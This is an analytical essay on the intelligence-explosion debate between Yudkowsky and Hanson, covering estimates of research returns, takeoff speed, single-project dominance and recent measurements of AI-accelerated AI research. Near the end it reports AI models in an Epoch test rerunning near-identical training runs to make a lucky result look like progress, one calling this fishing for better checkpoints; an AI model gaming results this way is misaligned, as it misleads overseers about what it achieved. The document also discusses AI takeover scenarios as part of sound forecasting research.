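The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a looser version of this model in *Superintelligence* (2014). He set the rate of change of intelligence equal to optimization power, the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If the system supplies the effort and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall's objection in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) is that recalcitrance may rise along with intelligence. If optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth is only linear. With λ = 1, Bostrom's case corresponds to an r of 1 and Benthall's to an r of one half, so measuring r can help decide between them.

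Benthall also argues that prediction, which any intelligent system needs, is hard to improve from within. A system can't calculate better than perfectly or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get new data from the outside world. Those limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far below them an AI would start.

Economists usually estimate r from a period when the growth rate is constant. Rising effort must then exactly offset rising difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that steady progress in computer chips required ever more research. Yudkowsky notes that computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment in research and factories, which would put r above 1. Carl Shulman made the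 same point by saying that Intel does not employ 343 million people. However, Intel's spending is an incomplete measure of effort, since the company also built on discoveries made elsewhere.

Several groups have made similar estimates for software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a study from the research organization Forethought, found that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gave further estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares all of these with a new estimate.

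| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |

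Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favors Yudkowsky, and all are above Benthall's one half. But most of the ranges include values below 1, and chess, the field Yudkowsky chose to show the power of software, has the lowest estimate. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on both research effort and results are very imperfect. Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, for instance, run from about threefold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, the low estimate gives an r of 1 and the high estimate gives 2.1.

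### From returns to forecasts

Forethought's researchers asked what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson concluded that the first systems able to do this might produce dramatically better ones within months. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These are judgments informed by a model, and they assume full automation.

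Cunningham and colleagues instead tested whether a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun, in which progress would keep speeding up even without more staff or computing power. They chose this wording because people use "recursive self-improvement" in conflicting ways. According to *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI research, and others only to strong feedback.

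They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

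The engineers probably overestimated their gain, so the true average may be below 9%. But that average covers a period when AI was becoming more useful for research, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about models in which ten chimpanzees could replace a person.

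Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions. AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and it must get more work out of each chip. Without the first, the tasks left to people hold back everything else, and without the second, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The return must be above 1 for both conditions, and it is 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second.

When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, though this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. An explosion followed in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of values for that rate and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier. It also leaves out full automation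 and counts better-than-human research judgment only as a gain in efficiency, though Yudkowsky expected the largest returns from better minds.

Using a single value of r also assumes that returns stay the same at every level of ability, which no one has shown. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" instead. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it. Progress could be fast on the parts of AI development that machines do well and then stall on the rest. Returns could also rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An r measured on today's systems, whether above or below 1, is therefore weak evidence about far more capable ones.

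### How long each cycle takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build and train an AI before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI can't reach infinite ability by any given date, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of improvements can happen before then. The folded-in Moore's Law reaches infinity in finite time only because each cycle takes half as long as the previous one.

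Generation time makes Yudkowsky's distinction between prompt and delayed returns more exact. A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but a hard takeoff doesn't require it. Suppose each cycle takes a month and makes an AI 50% better on some measure. The growth rate never rises, yet the AI is about 130 times better after a year. If each cycle took a year, the same gain would take twelve years. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

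The crucial unknown is how short the useful cycles can be. In Ord's examples, a cycle takes decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for better training methods, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. He expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky, whose main example of a quick return is better code. An AI might rewrite its training program in an hour and then wait months for the training to finish. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have repeatedly made training more efficient, so each run could be shorter than the last.

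### Does the growth of computing power count against the report?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware." Since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. On those figures, computing power has contributed somewhat more than algorithms. Yudkowsky also allowed that someone with money might instead "throw an unprecedented amount of computing power" at methods that scale, which describes the last decade well.

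He also claimed that, in fields where computers are visibly improving, new algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat old algorithms on a new one. For language models, Tadepalli uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, algorithms improve about 20,000-fold in ten years, compared with about 100-fold for chips that double in speed every eighteen months. Most of the growth in computing power came from buying more chips, so Yudkowsky was right on this comparison.

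However, many of the new algorithms work best on very large computers, so a ten-year-old computer would miss much of their benefit. Hans Gundlach and others, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. At the lower rate, ten years of better algorithms give a gain of about 58-fold, which is less than the gain from better chips.

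This weakens the case for an intelligence explosion from software alone. If the best new algorithms need larger computers, an AI that has used up the improvements available on its existing chips must wait for more chips. AI research also does badly on Yudkowsky's test of whether a field's laboratories close at night, because its computers keep running. By one estimate, experiments took up about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

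But developers now have far more computing power than anyone had in 2013, and Yudkowsky argued that more hardware raises the returns on better algorithms. An AI that learned to get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments could improve a great deal before it needed a new chip factory.

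## Would one AI project outrun the rest of the world?

Even if r is above 1 and AI research can keep speeding itself up, one project need not gain more than the others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with countries. Technology has compounded for a long time, but the most advanced economy has not kept pulling further ahead of the next one, because knowledge crosses borders. In 2013 China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, but no useful genes were passing between them.

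An AI takeoff could be local, happening inside one project, or global, spreading across a whole economy of AIs. Which one happens depends on how fast improvements spread compared with how fast they compound.

### Local and global takeoff

Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of each and warns that the conditions need not go together.

| Condition | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
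| Shared methods | AI designs differ too much for projects to trade improvements cheaply | AIs are similar enough to trade code and skills freely |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little of their research | Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Size of leads | A late spike in ability makes a lead of days decisive | Laggards catch up, and leads stay small |
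| Unity | One AI can spread onto more hardware and still pursue one set of goals | Large AIs split into parts with goals of their own |

A head start matters more when growth is faster. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead, but if it doubles every week, the leader has about 8,000 times the follower's ability.

Yudkowsky concludes that high enough returns produce a single winner almost regardless of the other conditions. In an example he calls too extreme to be plausible, a simple trick brings superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the finder has no reason to sell it, because keeping quiet for five seconds is worth more than any payment. He allows one exception, which is that very large minds might inevitably break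 up into conflicting parts.

The argument is valid, but it only applies if the takeoff is short compared with the gap between projects. If a takeoff lasted two years and the nearest rival were three months behind, the rival would have time to copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knew. Yudkowsky leans toward a local takeoff mostly because he expects very large returns, so a reader who doubts those returns has little other reason to expect a single winner. He also reports moving somewhat toward Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs improved faster because programmers shared their algorithms, and this helped persuade him that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable."

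A global takeoff would not automatically include people, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. Yudkowsky compares people to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital, so that it can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbors grow.

### What is a headcount worth?

To win alone, a project would have to out-research billions of people. Seven billion brains, each with 100 billion neurons, a thousand synapses per neuron and about a hundred firings a second, come to roughly 10^26 operations per second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could compete with far less. He ranks the ways to spend a given amount of computing power on minds as follows:

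quantity < (size, speed) < quality

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" argues that adding more minds helps least, making them larger or faster helps more, and improving their design helps most. Speed beats quantity because one fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones in turn, but ten slow ones can't always replace it, since some steps need the results of earlier ones. Size beats quantity because ten small processors with narrow links between them can do no better than one large one on any problem, and do much worse on many. Quality also beats quantity, since no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual output. Yudkowsky admits to "considerable handwaving" here. The case for size is the least secure, because brain volume correlates only about 0.3 with general intelligence among people.

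Yudkowsky also argues that science scales badly with the number of scientists. The profession grew enormously, yet he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Problems may have become harder as fast as fields hired people, or discoveries may have to come one after another. Either constraint would hold AIs back too. Yudkowsky favors explanations specific to humans. For example, old scientists defend old theories until they retire, and organizations may have room for only a few people who feel that their work matters. People also have to sleep, spend years in school, and explain their ideas in speech, whereas an AI could copy a trained mind.

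Copying researchers would be a real advantage, but the historical evidence for Yudkowsky's view is weak. His estimate of scientific progress is an impression, and he says the sociology of science isn't really his field. Steady progress in chip research has taken ever more effort, which supports the explanation that problems get harder, and copying researchers doesn't make problems easier.

Yudkowsky's most concrete case is a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet in 1999 against a team that more than fifty thousand people joined at some point. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put in so much effort in his life. Yudkowsky estimates that Kasparov had about 10^14 synapses and the team about 10^18.

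Yudkowsky later added a correction: Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussion, while the team had no access to his thinking. Yudkowsky says this weakens the evidence "substantially." The game was ambiguous evidence even before the correction, because the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, so pooling their ideas did help, and a majority vote among players of widely varying strength is a poor way to pool them.

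### Hanson's replies

Hanson's model of an economy of ems leaves out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Yudkowsky took this to imply that Hanson thought the returns on those were low. Hanson replied, in a comment on a draft, that leaving them out "doesn't mean I think such effects are so small as to be negligible," and that models usually have to neglect something important. Yudkowsky agreed but noted that everything Hanson had left out would push growth up, so the forecast was predictably too low. Given Hanson's reply, the em model is not evidence that better minds add little.

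In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson set out his objection to a local takeoff more fully. He defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks, and argued that it comes from having many good modules, or specialized parts. To out-innovate everyone else, a project would need better versions of thousands of modules. The rest of the world is already trying to improve the same things, and if better software speeds up programming, outsiders benefit nearly as much as the project does. A project could hide its discoveries, but it would then lose the revenue it needs to grow.

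Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher and had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He compared believers in a local takeoff to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and pictures one blacksmith forging it and waving it about in the town square.

Some of Hanson's argument now looks wrong. He expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities, and he expected progress to come from improving a great many parts. Within a few years, language models gained a wide range of abilities from one general design and a common training process. The leading labs are also no longer small projects with a tiny fraction of the field's resources. But his main question, what one project would know that the others couldn't soon learn, is still open.

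Hanson (2022) argued in *Foom update* that efforts to control a new thing usually depend on its details, so people have generally waited for concrete examples before planning. Nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. That is a fair description of history, but waiting works only if there is time to act after the first examples appear, which believers in a hard takeoff deny.

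Hanson has doubts about foom but predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth, according to *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an account of a conversation with him. He thinks the Earth's rulers then are unlikely to be very similar to us.

### AlphaGo Zero and the gradual alternative

The argument resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules and games against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky counted this against Hanson, who had put great weight on accumulated knowledge and specialized components, because AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson answered that a big gain in one game was little evidence about gains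 across the wide range of tasks that matter in the world.

Hanson was right that Go differs from most work. It has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate endless practice for itself. The language models that followed were much broader, as Yudkowsky had expected, but they learned from an enormous stock of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued to Hanson, because systems such as GPT-3 generalized widely from simple designs. He seems right about breadth, but this doesn't support his case that one project could outrun the rest, since other labs built comparable models within about two years.

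Christiano's 2018 case for a gradual takeoff doesn't rely on Hanson's modules. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, which will already have changed the world a great deal by the time the better one arrives. As a test, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year for four years, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

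Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky objected that regulation and other obstacles could keep early AIs from adding much to economic output, so the economy might look ordinary until the takeoff was nearly over. They had trouble finding near-term questions on which they disagreed, but they found one. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. This result favors Yudkowsky by about two to one on how fast AI would improve, but it gives little support to an abrupt jump, because both models had predecessors that were only somewhat weaker.

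### Protein folding as a threshold

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that can predict the shapes of proteins and build molecular factories has crossed "a threshold of great material capability." He wrote that if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter."

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020. It was a specialized system that couldn't write a program or hold a conversation, and six years later nobody has the molecular factories. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Within months of DeepMind's first results, academic researchers had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. A narrow tool that was built on shared data and soon nearly matched by others is much closer to what Hanson described.

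Yudkowsky's best defense is that predicting how a natural protein folds is only one step toward designing new proteins that work together as a machine, and that he expected a general intelligence to do the designing. He also allowed for "some smarter and faster route" to material power. Both points are fair, but they mean that a solved problem in biology no longer indicates how close an AI is to physical power, which leaves his scenario without a visible marker.

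### Stall or break through

Yudkowsky expected any self-improving mind either to stall without outside help or to break through into a fast intelligence explosion. He thought the range between these outcomes, where minds make slow, steady progress, need not be wide, and that any mind in it would be moving toward the explosion. He was very unsure how capable an AI had to be to break through. His median guess was somewhere between an improved optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, and a fast John von Neumann working on many lines of thought at once. He also described a case in which people have to make most of the improvements until AIs can do real computer science.

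METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

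Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labor. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor has sped up, the labor speedup must be the square of the algorithmic one, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speedup. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

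She compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. That is what Yudkowsky's ranking of speed above quantity predicts, although the figure comes from a simple model, not a measurement. The figure also exceeds the ninefold gain that Cunningham and colleagues calculated would have made acceleration self-sustaining. But the internal models behind the newer figures probably score higher on the group's capability index, which raises the gain required, so it isn't clear that Anthropic has met the condition.

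The research group Epoch AI tested how well AIs do research by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after a correction for slower training, and seems to have copied older techniques to do it. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that a lucky one would look like progress, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

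Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still didn't match it, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. This evidence comes from only one method, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

The two findings are compatible, because AI can make human-led research much faster and still fail to do the whole job alone. The models in Epoch's test stalled when they worked alone, as Yudkowsky would expect of minds below the threshold. At Anthropic, where people and AIs work together, progress has neither stalled nor exploded. Christiano predicted this kind of progress, with AI that is fairly good at AI research arriving before AI that is superb at it. Yudkowsky's claim was about a mind without outside help, so METR's finding doesn't refute it.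 But the claim drew attention away from the stage the world is now in.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that this stage may be short. In early 2025 AI gave engineers little measurable help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though outsiders can't check how firm this finding is because Anthropic redacted the analysis. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. If he is right, the stage will have lasted two or three years. That is brief by the standards of economic history, but governments would have had time to respond, since Yudkowsky estimated that they react in weeks or months.

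In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The conditions today

Events favor Hanson over Yudkowsky on whether AI projects would share methods. Hanson expected the many competing approaches to AI to narrow to a few good ones, and nearly all leading language models now use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Labs still can't copy a skill directly from one trained network to another, as Yudkowsky could reply, but they can transfer some of it by training a model on a rival's outputs.

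Secrecy among AI labs supports Yudkowsky's view that one project could outrun the rest. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from learning anything that would speed up their own work. Hanson's best answer is that the labs sell access to their models even though they keep their methods secret, so customers everywhere, including other programmers, benefit.

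The number of projects slightly favors Yudkowsky's view. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, far fewer than the number of AI projects in a global takeoff scenario. But several of these companies are close in capability, and a few strong competitors may be enough to stop any one of them from pulling away.

Secrecy has given AI developers only short leads so far, which favors Hanson's view. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

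Yudkowsky has two good replies. The comparison covers only released models, and the labs have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap is larger. A three-month gap could also be decisive if growth became fast enough, for example if ability doubled every week, though METR's doubled pace is much slower than that. A lab could try to lengthen its lead by keeping its best model to itself, so that rivals couldn't learn from its outputs. But it would then lose the sales that pay for its chips, a problem Hanson raised in 2014, unless the hidden model could earn the money some other way.
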